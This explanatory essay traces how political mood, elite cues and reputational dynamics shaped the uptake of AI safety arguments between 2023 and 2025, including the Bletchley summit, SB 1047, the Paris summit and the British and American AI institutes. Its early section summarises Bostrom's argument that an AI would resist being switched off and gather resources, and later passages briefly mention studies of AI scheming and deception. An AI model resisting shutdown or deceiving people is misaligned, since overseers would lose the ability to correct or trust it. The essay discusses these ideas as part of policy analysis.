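# How public and elite reception of AI safety arguments changes with the political mood

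## What political mood and reputation mean, and how they are measured

AI safety arguments are claims that advanced artificial intelligence could cause harm on a very large scale, up to the loss of human control and human extinction, and that preventing this deserves priority. Governments took these arguments up in 2023 but had mostly turned away from them by early 2025. In 2026, laboratory heads, the White House and voters are openly fighting over them. Other bodies of thought, including Keynesian economics, nuclear arms control and climate science, have gone through similar changes in standing, and political scientists and sociologists have developed ways to describe these changes.

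The core of the AI argument is much older than these swings. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone trace it to the mathematician I. J. Good in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023). Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat humans at all intellectual work would also design better machines than humans can. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Nick Bostrom later added two claims about the goals of such a machine. The first is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a brilliant system need not have decent aims. The second is that nearly every goal gives a system the same reasons to keep running, gather resources and stop people from interfering, since it can't achieve its goal if it is switched off. In Bostrom's example, a machine with the task of making as many paperclips as possible converts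 the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory, without any ill will. Getting an AI system to behave according to the values of the people it works for is called the alignment problem, which Burden and colleagues describe as unsolved.

One weakness in this argument is that much of the early reasoning treats an AI as a perfect maximiser of some single quantity. Burden and colleagues point out that humans are generally intelligent without obviously being such maximisers. Whether advanced AI would be is an open question, and much reasonable disagreement depends on it.

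### Belief, salience, respectability and resources

The claim that AI safety has "lost" could mean any of four things. People may no longer believe the argument. They may believe it but no longer give it much weight when they vote or set priorities, which is a loss of salience. Officials, legislators, executives, leading scientists and major media who once adopted or tolerated the argument may now ignore or attack it, which is a loss of respectability. Or the people who work on AI safety may have lost their funding, posts or legal mandate.

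Belief in AI risk, the political attention it gets and its respectability often change separately. A voter can think AI might end in catastrophe and still vote on the price of groceries. A minister can stop mentioning the subject in speeches while the research office that a predecessor set up keeps hiring. Respectability can also rise without a matching change in belief. Burden and colleagues recall that the astronomer Martin Rees once placed Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, who both predicted runaway machine intelligence early on, "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe". Rees later co-edited the academic volume in which their history of the field appears. He need not have adopted Kurzweil's view of the future to do that, because the subject had become one that a senior scientist could put his name to.

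One can lead to another. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* won praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk, and Burden and colleagues think the publicity may have contributed to the growth in research and funding that followed.

Belief, salience, resources and respectability each need their own measure. Pollsters measure belief by asking people about it. For salience, they often ask people to name the most important problem facing the country. This is a rough measure, because mentions go up when a problem gets worse as well as when people come to care about it more. Budgets and staff numbers are fairly good measures of resources. Respectability has no standard index, so historians have to infer it from speeches, laws, appointments and newspaper columns.

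### Mood and the thermostat

Political mood is the general direction in which a public leans on what government should do, as distinct from its view on any one question. The standard measure for the United States is the policy mood index of the political scientist James Stimson. *On the Meaning & Measurement of Mood* (Stimson 2012) describes it as a measure of left/right preferences over policy choices. The index is built from ordinary polls. *Policy Moods* (Stimson and Coggins) counts nearly 400 survey questions, asked a total of almost 8,000 times over 70 years. Pollsters drop old questions and add new ones, so the method compares answers to the same question in different years and extracts the movement that many questions share. The series Stimson posts on his *Data* page runs from 1952 to 2024.

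According to CNN's (2019) account of Stimson's work, the desire for liberal government tends to rise under Republican presidents and fall under Democratic ones. The index's estimate for 2018 was the most liberal in the series up to then, slightly above 1961, which the Comparative Agendas Project's *Policy Mood Dataset Updated* (2019) attributed to an expected reaction against Donald Trump. Yet in a Gallup poll from September 2018, which CNN also cites, 50% of Americans thought the government did too much and 44% thought it should do more. A "liberal" mood is therefore liberal compared with other years, and does not mean that a majority wants more government.

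Mood also doesn't determine what people think about a particular issue. In *What moves (spending) mood?*, Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin (2025) studied American preferences on education, the environment, health and welfare spending between 1973 and 2019. A single common factor accounted for slightly more than half the variation. The rest was specific to each issue, ranging from 28% for the environment to 57% for education. They note that opinion on abortion hardly moves with opinion on other issues. No survey question about AI has been asked for nearly as long, so it is unknown how closely opinion on AI follows the general mood.

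Why would the public lean against its own government? Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, proposed a simple answer. Surveys rarely ask people how much of a policy they want. They ask whether people want more or less than they are getting, and that depends on two things:

R = P* − P

Here P* is the level of policy that people want, P is the level they have, and R is the demand for more policy, or for less when R is negative. On an invented scale, 0 means no rules for AI and 100 means a ban.

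| Situation | P* | P | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Government repeals rules | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Government repeals rules, and the public cools on regulation | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| Government regulates up to the level people want | 60 | 60 | 0 |

When policy falls from 50 to 30 and P* stays at 60, demand for more regulation rises from 10 to 30, although nobody has changed their mind. In the third row, people want less regulation than they used to, yet demand for more still rises by half. A pollster who asks whether government should do more is measuring only R, and cannot tell from the answer whether policy or P* has changed.

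Wlezien tested the idea using the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll that has asked in the same words since 1973 whether the country is spending too much, too little or about the right amount. He measured net support for more spending as the share answering "too little" minus the share answering "too much", and compared changes in it with what Congress had appropriated. For defence, from 1977 to 1991, a 1% real increase in appropriations was associated with a 2.7-point fall in net support. P*, the level of spending the public prefers, also moved. When Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union rose by a point, net support for defence spending rose by about two thirds of a point that year and by nearly as much again the next.

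With social programmes, people reacted mostly to social spending as a whole rather than to the budget of the particular programme. The reaction was weak, about 0.18 of a point for each 1%, a fifteenth of the response on defence. Wlezien's explanation is that people can easily find news about the defence budget but not about any one social programme. In the Niskanen Center podcast *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), he and Stuart Soroka report that television and newspaper coverage gives a good signal of where national policy is heading, and that the public as a whole responds to it, including people who follow politics less closely.

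Fifteen annual observations are not many, but the later work with Van Hauwaert and Carlin, on data up to 2019, again finds people adjusting to total social spending. It also finds that P* drifts upwards as the economy grows. The model is about as well established as anything in this field. Applying it to AI takes some care because AI policy has no single figure, like a defence budget, for newspapers to report each year. If polls show support for AI rules rising while a government is repealing them, that is weak evidence that anyone has been persuaded.

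### Cues and cascades

Most people have no time to study AI policy, so they may adopt the position of a political leader they trust. The position a leader signals is called an elite cue. Elite cues and the thermostatic effect both begin with what politicians do, but they predict different changes in opinion. In a thermostatic response, the public moves against the government, and supporters of both parties move in the same direction. People who follow elite cues move towards their own leaders. If those leaders disagree, the parties' voters drift apart until opinion on the issue lines up with party membership, a process called partisan sorting. An average over the whole public can miss this sorting completely, because a rise in one party cancels a fall in the other. Researchers can tell the two effects apart by breaking the poll down by party.

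In a mixed case, people use the president's party as a hint about policy and then favor moving policy in the opposite direction. Van Hauwaert and colleagues tested for this and found that, with actual spending held constant, net support for more social spending was about three points lower under a Democratic president than under a Republican one. The response to spending hardly weakened when they added the president's party to the model, so the public seems to react to both. Wlezien found no such party effect in 1995, but later studies do, which suggests that Americans have come to rely more on the party label. Because AI is hard to follow, the label may be most of the information many people have about AI policy.

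All of this takes stated opinions at face value, but the economist Timur Kuran argued in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide it for as long as the opposition looks weak. He calls this preference falsification. A regime that looks unshakeable can then quickly lose its support after a minor event makes the opposition look slightly larger, because each person who speaks up makes it safer for the next. This is called a preference cascade.

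Suppose ten legislators all worry privately about AI. The first will say so whatever the others do, the second will speak once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on, so all ten end up speaking. If the second legislator were slightly more timid and waited for two colleagues, only the first would speak, and the chamber would look indifferent even though all ten were just as worried.

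This is why Kuran thinks such changes take nearly everyone by surprise. In an interview with Persuasion, he recalled that Lenin told an audience a few weeks before the February Revolution of 1917 that he would never live to see the great revolution. Anyone can invoke hidden preferences after the event to explain any sudden change, so the idea is useful only where diaries, private letters or anonymous surveys from before the change show that people already held the view they later voiced. Officials may also have voiced alarm about AI when it was in fashion while feeling little of it, in which case their support for the argument could fall without any change in what they believed.

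### Who makes a reputation last

Mood, cues and cascades explain why opinion moves. They explain less well why one idea recovers after a decade of disfavor and another does not, and sociologists are more useful on that question. Gary Alan Fine treats a reputation as social property, distinct from the opinion that one individual forms of another. *Difficult Reputations*, Vivian's review of Fine's book of the same name, quotes him as calling it "a shared, established image". Certain people have an interest in building that image up or tearing it down, and Fine calls them reputational entrepreneurs.

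Fine's best case is Warren Harding, who regularly comes last in rankings of American presidents. *Hail to the Crook?* (*Reason*, 1996), in which Fine tells the story, describes Harding as exceptionally popular when he died in August 1923. The Teapot Dome scandal then revealed that his former interior secretary had taken bribes from oilmen, apparently without Harding's knowledge. His successor, Calvin Coolidge, had an election to win and kept his distance. Harding's old supporters drifted away or were forced out, which left his opponents to define him. The release of his papers in the 1960s led some serious historians to judge him more kindly, but this made little difference to his reputation. The essay appeared in a libertarian magazine and praises Harding's small-government policies, so it is itself a minor act of reputational entrepreneurship. The corruption was real, but it does not by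 itself explain why the scandal damaged Harding's reputation so much more than that of Coolidge, who belonged to the same administration.

Etching was hugely popular between 1880 and 1930, then went out of fashion. In *Etched in Memory*, Lang and Lang (1990) followed 286 British and American etchers, half of them women, to find out why some were forgotten more thoroughly than others. They attribute much of the difference to the peers, family and collectors who preserved and promoted an artist's work after the artist's death, often for their own gain. Artists with a high standing in life had such people around them.

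Zhang, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) tested this on a much larger scale in *The fragility of artists’ reputations from 1795 to 2020*. Using 32 billion words from 20 American newspapers, they measured whether the names of over 3,300 artists appeared near words like "talented" or words like "mediocre". Reputations fell by nearly one standard deviation per century after death, and the artists who were most admired while alive fell furthest. Lower visibility accounted for about a third of the decline. Among painters, changes in taste accounted for about 30%. Part of the conflict with the Langs comes from definitions, since being remembered is different from being admired. But the study is still evidence against assuming that early prestige protects a reputation.

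They also asked 500 people about 50 well-known artists whose reputations had in fact declined, and over 63% of the answers were that the artist's reputation had held steady or risen. This is probably because people think of the dead artists who are most mentioned today, and the top 50 of those did gain a little reputation after death. Anyone who collects stories of ideas that lost favor and recovered runs the same risk, because ideas that never recovered are harder to recall.

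Fields of research also have reputations. *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) tries to explain which movements succeed, defining a movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people in a field are unhappy with the field's central tendencies. It is more likely to succeed when it has access to money, jobs and prestige, and when it has places such as laboratories, conferences and departments where members can meet recruits. Its success also depends on whether members can frame their ideas to fit what others in the field already care about. The theory does not list being right as one of these conditions. In an interview, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014), Frickel said that new ideas are necessary but not sufficient,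 and that the ones that win have champions who organise, build alliances and defeat challengers. The interviewer worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded to work on safe AI, so at least some people in AI safety were studying how movements succeed long before governments took an interest in the field.

Frickel and Gross drew their four propositions from selected cases and offered them as a starting point. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) objects that the propositions list favourable conditions without showing in detail how particular institutions and networks produced a particular result. The theory also explains how movements rise much better than how they decline, which is a larger gap for the study of ideas that fall from favour. Frickel himself said in the interview that nobody had yet traced how such movements emerge and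 decline over long periods.

### What to ask of each case

The fall therefore has to be worked out from cases, which are only comparable if we ask the same questions about each one. What did the proponents themselves claim, as opposed to what critics later attributed to them? Did the mood change because of an election, a war, a recession or an organised opposition, or because government did what people had asked for and the demand ran out? Which did the field lose: belief, salience, respectability or resources? What survived, and who funded it? If there was a recovery, what caused it?

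The last and hardest question is whether evidence explains the change better than politics does. It is hard because people on the winning side nearly always say that evidence changed people's minds. One check is whether reception changed before the damaging findings came out, in which case the findings cannot have caused the change. Another is whether the change split along party lines. Evidence is available to everybody, so when one party's officials and voters abandon an idea and the other party's keep it, the evidence is unlikely to be the main reason.

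## How governments took up AI risk in 2023 and turned away by 2025

In November 2023, 28 governments signed a declaration on the dangers of advanced AI. Fifteen months later, the American vice-president told the third summit in the same series that he had not come to talk about AI safety. People have blamed this turn on Donald Trump, competition with China, lobbyists, a cryptocurrency fraud, or the absence of the predicted disasters. Most of these causes have dates, so a timeline can rule some of them out.

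### The rise

Public alarm about AI and the commercial race both began with ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot that OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, cites a Pew poll in which 58% of American adults had heard of ChatGPT within four months. In the same period, Google's managers declared a "code red" and Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI.

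OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, responded with an open letter dated 22 March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They wanted the pause to be "verifiable" but, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, did not explain how anyone would verify it. The institute added in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for an end to all AI research or for the withdrawal of products already on sale.

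The letter eventually collected 31,810 signatures, but no leading laboratory paused. Within days, four AI experts whose work it cited expressed concern about it, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Elon Musk had signed the letter, and his foundation was a major donor to the institute. Musk also began planning his own AI company in the months after ChatGPT's release, which hurt the letter's credibility.

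On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The statement was much easier to sign than the pause letter because it committed nobody to any policy. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether it was a marketing ploy.

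Scientists and executives had now endorsed the argument, but governments still had to act on it. Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, gives a plausible account of how they came to do so. In 2023 politicians knew that they did not understand AI and readily admitted it. Safety advocates could explain the technology well, so politicians listened to them and heard their conclusions along with the explanation. Leicht's main example is Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, who met prominent advocates repeatedly. His government put £100 million into an AI model taskforce that later became the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The G7 group of rich democracies drew up a code of conduct for AI developers that heavily emphasized risk, including the risk that a model might copy itself.

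In the United States, President Biden signed executive order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order directed more than 50 federal bodies to carry out over 100 specific actions (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024, *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*). Its opening lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs and weak competition as well as threats to national security (Biden administration, 2023, *Executive Order 14110*). This breadth made it a programme that many Democrats could support, but it also put the argument about losing control of AI into the same document as some of the most partisan subjects in American politics.

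Two days later Sunak's government opened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a declaration there, the UK government (2023) announced. Chambers, in the trade magazine *Technology Record*, highlighted its warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". But *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities", so the governments put the benefits first even at the high point of concern. On the second day ten countries and the EU discussed safety testing with ten companies, including Meta and the French start-up Mistral. The UK government's record of that session, *Safety Testing* (2023), does not list China among the participants. A minister later told the UK Parliament that Britain had launched the world's first AI safety institute and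 that Bengio would lead an international report on the science.

### The reversal

The first setback came at OpenAI, about two weeks after Bletchley. On 17 November 2023 the company's board, which ran the business on behalf of a nonprofit with a duty to humanity, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the formal power to remove him but could not sustain the decision against opposition from employees and investors. The directors did not give safety as their reason, but many people read the affair as a failed revolt by the safety camp.

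In the same season, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act and proposed that companies regulate themselves instead. Eighteen months earlier, Kraus notes, France had proposed extending the act to cover these models.

The biggest American fight over AI regulation in 2024 was about SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it in September after the legislature passed it. According to Air Street Press' *Vibe shifts*, a newsletter by an AI investor, the big technology companies either opposed the bill or lobbied hard to weaken it. Their response counts against the view that the extinction statement was a marketing ploy or a plot to burden smaller competitors with regulation. A company with that plan should have welcomed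 SB 1047, because the bill would have hurt its open-source rivals.

Diplomacy and research on AI safety continued in 2024, even as attempts to write binding law ran into opposition. Governments met again in Seoul, where companies made further safety commitments, and in the autumn the United States announced an international network of safety institutes.

The change became much more abrupt when Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's AI order the same day. The order was the 59th item on a list, judging by the paragraph letter, (ggg), cited for the revocation in the statutory notes to *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. A follow-up order in the Federal Register (2025) required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write a new action plan.

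In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to the Bletchley and Seoul summits, that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (transcript in The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). More than 60 countries, including China, endorsed the summit's declaration on responsible AI. The United States did not, and neither did Britain, which had started the series. The Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*, also quotes Altman, who had signed the extinction statement 21 months before, as saying that Europeans "don't have to regulate more". Even the head of the European Commission promised to cut red tape.

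Other governments followed a similar course in the first half of 2025. The European Commission withdrew a planned directive on AI liability. The British government kept delaying its AI bill, and both Britain and the United States removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. When G7 leaders met in Canada in June, they issued a statement on AI and prosperity in which, by Kraus's count, the word "safety" does not appear. The remaining worries were mostly about power grids and about countries or firms being left behind. Kraus also traces the G7's earlier statements, and those from 2016 to 2018 were mostly enthusiastic about AI too, so the cautious language of 2023 was the exception.

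In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium that would have blocked most state AI laws without putting federal ones in their place. Later that month the White House published its AI Action Plan, which has a section on removing "red tape" and says AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". The plan addresses some AI risks, but it also recommends removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's voluntary guidance on managing AI risk.

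Senators could vote against the moratorium for reasons other than AI safety, such as protecting children, musicians or a state's right to make its own laws, and a provision that is clearly going to lose attracts few last-minute defenders. But the vote did not split along party lines, as it should have if Republicans had come to regard every restriction on AI as a Democratic project. States led by both parties also kept passing AI laws. Kraus counts 18 new laws in California, along with a Texas act on responsible AI and a Utah law on mental health chatbots.

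### Which explanations fit the dates?

A change of government explains the American events of 2025 well. Air Street Press notes that Republicans had already promised in their 2024 election platform to repeal Biden's order, and the order's place on a long list suggests that Trump was clearing away his predecessor's work in general. The change also explains the tone of Republican criticism. In April 2025, Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate's commerce committee, accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with Biden-era censorship on race and gender. To people who shared his view, a researcher worried about engineered viruses and an official worried about biased hiring software belonged to the same camp, because the Biden administration had put both worries in one order.

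Trump cannot have caused the shifts that came before his election, though. France changed sides a year before it, and Newsom, a Democrat, issued his veto five weeks before it. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, signed one of the main state AI laws in 2024 but by 2025 supported a federal moratorium on such laws. Trump's effect on events abroad after January 2025 is harder to judge. Kraus thinks some foreign leaders avoided AI policies that might annoy Washington, which is likely enough. American influence had worked in the other direction under Biden, when the G7 based its code of conduct largely on promises that companies had made to the White House.

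Competition with China explains the change less well, because it was already intense when concern about AI safety was rising. The Biden administration restricted chip exports to China and discussed AI risk with Xi Jinping in the same period, and the two presidents reached an agreement on limiting AI in nuclear decisions. China also signed both the Bletchley and the Paris declarations, so rivalry doesn't rule out an interest in safety. The best-known shock came in late January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model wiped a record sum off Nvidia's market value. By then Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order on AI, as his party had promised months before. DeepSeek probably made that decision easier to defend.

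The evidence that lobbying influenced a government looks strongest in France. Mistral, founded in 2023, raised €105 million that June. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, was a former French minister for digital affairs and a founding member of President Macron's party. He warned that the AI Act "could kill Mistral" if compliance cost too much, and by the end of the year France was opposing the rules. The timing fits and O had obvious political connections, but this doesn't prove that lobbying changed France's position. Macron had supported start-ups for years and may have needed little persuading once France had an AI company worth protecting.

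A similar thing happened in California, where companies whose leaders had called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority did not want SB 1047. The leaders may have been sincere in 2023, but their statement committed them to nothing, while the bill would have imposed duties on specific firms. Much of the elite support for AI safety arguments was similarly general, so it was bound to shrink once governments proposed binding rules, whoever won the next election. The costs of regulation, and opposition from the companies that would bear them, seem to have started governments' turn away from AI risk in late 2023 and 2024. The change of administration in America then made that turn hostile and, within the country, partisan.

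Wlezien's thermostat model suggests that interest may also have fallen because governments had already acted. By the end of 2024 they had supplied a good deal of what safety advocates had asked for, including testing of the leading models before release, so some officials could reasonably feel that they had dealt with the problem. Air Street Press argues roughly this when it says that "Team Safety" got much of what it wanted. But this doesn't explain the repeal of the executive order or the speech in Paris denouncing safety.

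### Effective altruism, FTX and an Oxford closure

Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the money available. It began with causes such as malaria nets and later made AI risk one of its top priorities. Its best-known donor in 2022 was Sam Bankman-Fried, the billionaire owner of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who planned to give large sums to projects concerned with the long-term future. FTX collapsed that autumn, and it emerged that he had defrauded his customers.

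The extinction statement, Biden's order and the Bletchley summit all came in the year after FTX failed, so AI safety's decline did not start with that scandal, though some critics date the movement's decline from it. A scandal can do damage later if opponents use it, as Harding's did. But Cruz's complaint in 2025 was about race and gender, and Leicht lists the field's political handicaps at length without mentioning FTX.

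AI safety's tie to effective altruism may have done more harm through the field's funding and social habits. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field in which one funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given over $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. Researchers, funders and laboratory staff often share offices and friends. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, discloses in the article that it depends on the same funder, so the criticism comes from within the field. A field with few donors and a tight social circle can move fast, but it has few outside allies to defend it when a government turns hostile.

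Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024. Bostrom had founded it in 2005, and its staff did much of the early work on AI risk. The closure appears from the record to have had a cause other than the political turn away from AI risk.

According to the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement, the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release and FTX's collapse. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) reports that the institute had outgrown the faculty and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Its staff cared more about ideas that might change the world than about the papers in leading journals that the faculty valued. Getting one small grant paid into the institute's account, after both the donor and the university had approved it, took reading and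 writing 308 emails, an amount of work that one administrator jokingly named "the Oxford". Staff also caused minor irritation at the university by, for example, using Gmail or travelling without risk assessments. When Open Philanthropy, the institute's biggest donor, asked the vice-chancellor to give it more independence, the request was badly received.

Scandal added to the trouble. FTX's collapse embarrassed the institute, which by then shared a building with effective altruist organisations. In January 2023 Bostrom published a racist email he had written in 1996, along with an apology, because he expected a critic to release it. Oxford suspended him, investigated, and in August cleared him of holding racist views. Later that year the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Bostrom told Ough that Oxford attributed the decision to a lack of capacity to manage the institute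 and denied that the email had played any part.

Most of this account comes from the institute's side. The faculty's chairman declined to comment, and the university gave only a short general statement. Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* quotes a similar complaint about "gradual suffocation" from a report by Anders Sandberg, who had worked there almost from the start. Even so, the freeze began in 2020, before the scandals, so they cannot have been the original cause. The Future of Humanity Institute had famous ideas and willing donors, but it needed its host's permission to hire people and accept money, and it lost that permission. It closed between the Bletchley and Seoul summits, when AI risk had more official attention than ever. Within four months, Oxford had announced a new AI lab in the same faculty.

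### Was the retreat a correction?

Accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster and regard most restrictions as harmful, think governments panicked in 2023 and later realized they had overreacted. They therefore see no need to explain the events of 2024 and 2025 by money or party politics.

There is a good case for governments' turn away from AI risk. Air Street Press argues that by the end of 2024, much of what people had feared had not happened. AI fakes had not caused the predicted collapse of public information during elections. The danger of AI-assisted biological weapons remained mostly hypothetical. Autonomous agents were too unreliable for sophisticated crime, and many alarming results in safety research depended on convoluted attacks that would be hard to repeat outside a laboratory. Meanwhile, the technology was becoming useful and profitable. Each year of unnecessary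 delay deprives people of medicines, productivity gains and new companies, usually without their knowing it.

An accelerationist can also cite Leicht, who is sympathetic to AI safety. If advocates succeeded in 2023 because they reached politicians before anyone else did, the politicians were responding to access and novelty, with little evidence. Once they had heard other views and used the technology themselves, they revised their opinion, as sensible people should. On this account, the rise in concern was the distortion, and the G7 returned to its 2018 position in 2025.

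Much of Air Street Press's criticism is right about 2023, but it is weaker as an argument against the central claim. The extinction statement warned about future systems, while most of the harms on Air Street's list are ones that the systems of 2024 might have caused. The failure of those limited systems to cause a disaster is weak evidence about what much more capable ones could do. Air Street Press also appeals to Amara's law, which says that people overestimate a technology in the short term and underestimate it in the long term. If the rule holds for AI, people were also wrong to be so calm in 2024.

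The limited accident at Three Mile Island turned opinion against nuclear power, but Leicht writes that AI "could go well up until it goes really badly". An accelerationist may fairly reply that this argument is hard to test because it doesn't count years without disaster as evidence. The best answer is to look at intermediate signs, such as whether models in controlled tests are getting better at deceiving people or helping with weapons. A run of reassuring results would count against the argument.

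The timing is also evidence against the view that governments were correcting an earlier mistake. France changed its position within a year of ChatGPT's release, before there had been time to learn much from the absence of disasters. If new evidence had driven the turn, officials would probably have cited test results and lowered their estimates of particular risks. Most of them talked about other things instead. Vance, for example, talked mostly about opportunity, jobs and foreign regulators. Some officials probably did grow less worried as nothing terrible happened, which would have made them easier to lobby.

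### The argument over what to do next

Advocates of AI safety disagreed about how to respond. Leicht, writing after the Paris summit, thinks the methods they used in 2023 cannot work again, because politicians now believe they understand AI, and they can find out with one search which side an expert took on SB 1047.

Leicht considers three other sources of political influence and finds that the AI safety field has none of them. Voters say they support safety rules but rank the issue far below others. No party has adopted it. Republicans treat it as a Democratic cause, and Democrats barely protested when Trump dismantled their own policies. The third source is what Leicht calls "Secret Congress", the quiet bipartisan deals that pass because nobody is paying attention. Those deals work for cheap measures, but slowing down AI companies would be expensive.

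He thinks renaming safety as "security" won't help unless advocates give up some of their demands. He also warns them against easy victories, whether in state legislatures or in alliance with groups that have other grievances against AI, because opponents would blame the safety movement for every unpopular clause.

The Senate vote a few months later counts against that last piece of advice, because it protected the kind of state laws that Leicht thought were a distraction. Letting each state regulate AI turned out to have far more support in Congress than the goal of preventing extinction had ever had. Leicht could answer that blocking a ban is much easier than passing a good law, and that laws in Texas or Utah are unlikely to determine how the most powerful systems behave.

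Whittlestone, who advises on AI policy at a British think tank, is less gloomy in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*. She suggests trying to raise political interest while also looking for safety policies that serve aims governments already have. A government that cares about growth might pay for AI tools that speed up vaccine development, which would also help against an engineered virus. One that cares about national security has its own reasons to test what new models can do. Whittlestone insists, and Leicht agrees, that the overlap must be genuine, because politicians will notice if old demands come back under a new label.

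Her other suggestion is to draft laws now for when interest returns, perhaps after an accident. Leicht thinks a useful warning may never come, because the first serious accident might also be a catastrophe. Both can be right, because keeping a draft law ready takes little effort and it would be foolish to have no other plan.

People also disagree about who should be in the movement. Leicht traces its lack of public support to effective altruists' early decision to persuade elites and leave the general public alone. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for a broader base. The insularity article describes a related problem in science, where many researchers publish on their own forums because journals are too slow, and so give up the outside scrutiny that makes other people trust a result. One group of critics compares current studies of scheming by AI systems with the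 ape-language research of 50 years ago, when committed researchers read too much into their animals' behavior.

*Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* raises the more basic objection that advocates who try to control events tend to provoke resistance, then grow more worried and seek even more control. The essay recommends making contributions that will help if others cooperate, and trusting that more people will join as AI becomes more capable. This requires more political judgement than the movement needed when it was small. Rules against open models, for instance, could hinder outside researchers who study how those models work, and central control over AI could give a future government a dangerous amount of power.

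The field had enough people and money during this debate. Applications to MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer reports that admission was nearly as competitive as at Harvard.

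## The British and American AI safety institutes after the turn

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and both dropped "safety" from the name in the first half of 2025. The institutes do similar work, testing the most advanced AI models, often before release, and telling their governments what the models can do. By November 2026 the British institute had several times the budget and staff of the American one, and ministers had just promised it more money. The American institute had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its assessments of models. Neither has ever had regulatory powers, so those can't explain the difference.

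### Two offices with little law behind them

The British institute grew out of Sunak's £100 million taskforce. Its first brief was broad and, as Kraus notes, included a pledge to study bias and misinformation. The institute has no direct regulatory powers, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, and it sees unreleased models only because companies have agreed to show them.

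The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. A wiki article, the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, gives its initial budget as $10 million and its first director as Elizabeth Kelly, who took the post in February 2024. More than 280 organisations joined its consortium. But FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* points out that Congress has never authorized the institute. The executive branch set it up alone, and a later president could in principle have closed it just as easily.

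The two institutes cooperated closely at first. NIST lists a joint test of an unreleased model among the American institute's early publications.

### What each government changed

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in Britain's Labour government, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit, that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government said the new name reflected the institute's "focus on serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

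Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with a narrower remit and a new team on criminal misuse. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, gave a more consistent account, saying that the focus had been on security from the start. If he was right, Kyle had mostly dropped work that the institute was doing little of anyway.

Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the government had moved work on bias to other programmes in his department. He also cited the warning in Bengio's international report that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. A minister who wanted to play down the argument about losing control of AI had no need to include that warning, and Kyle repeated the passage in a written statement to Parliament (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

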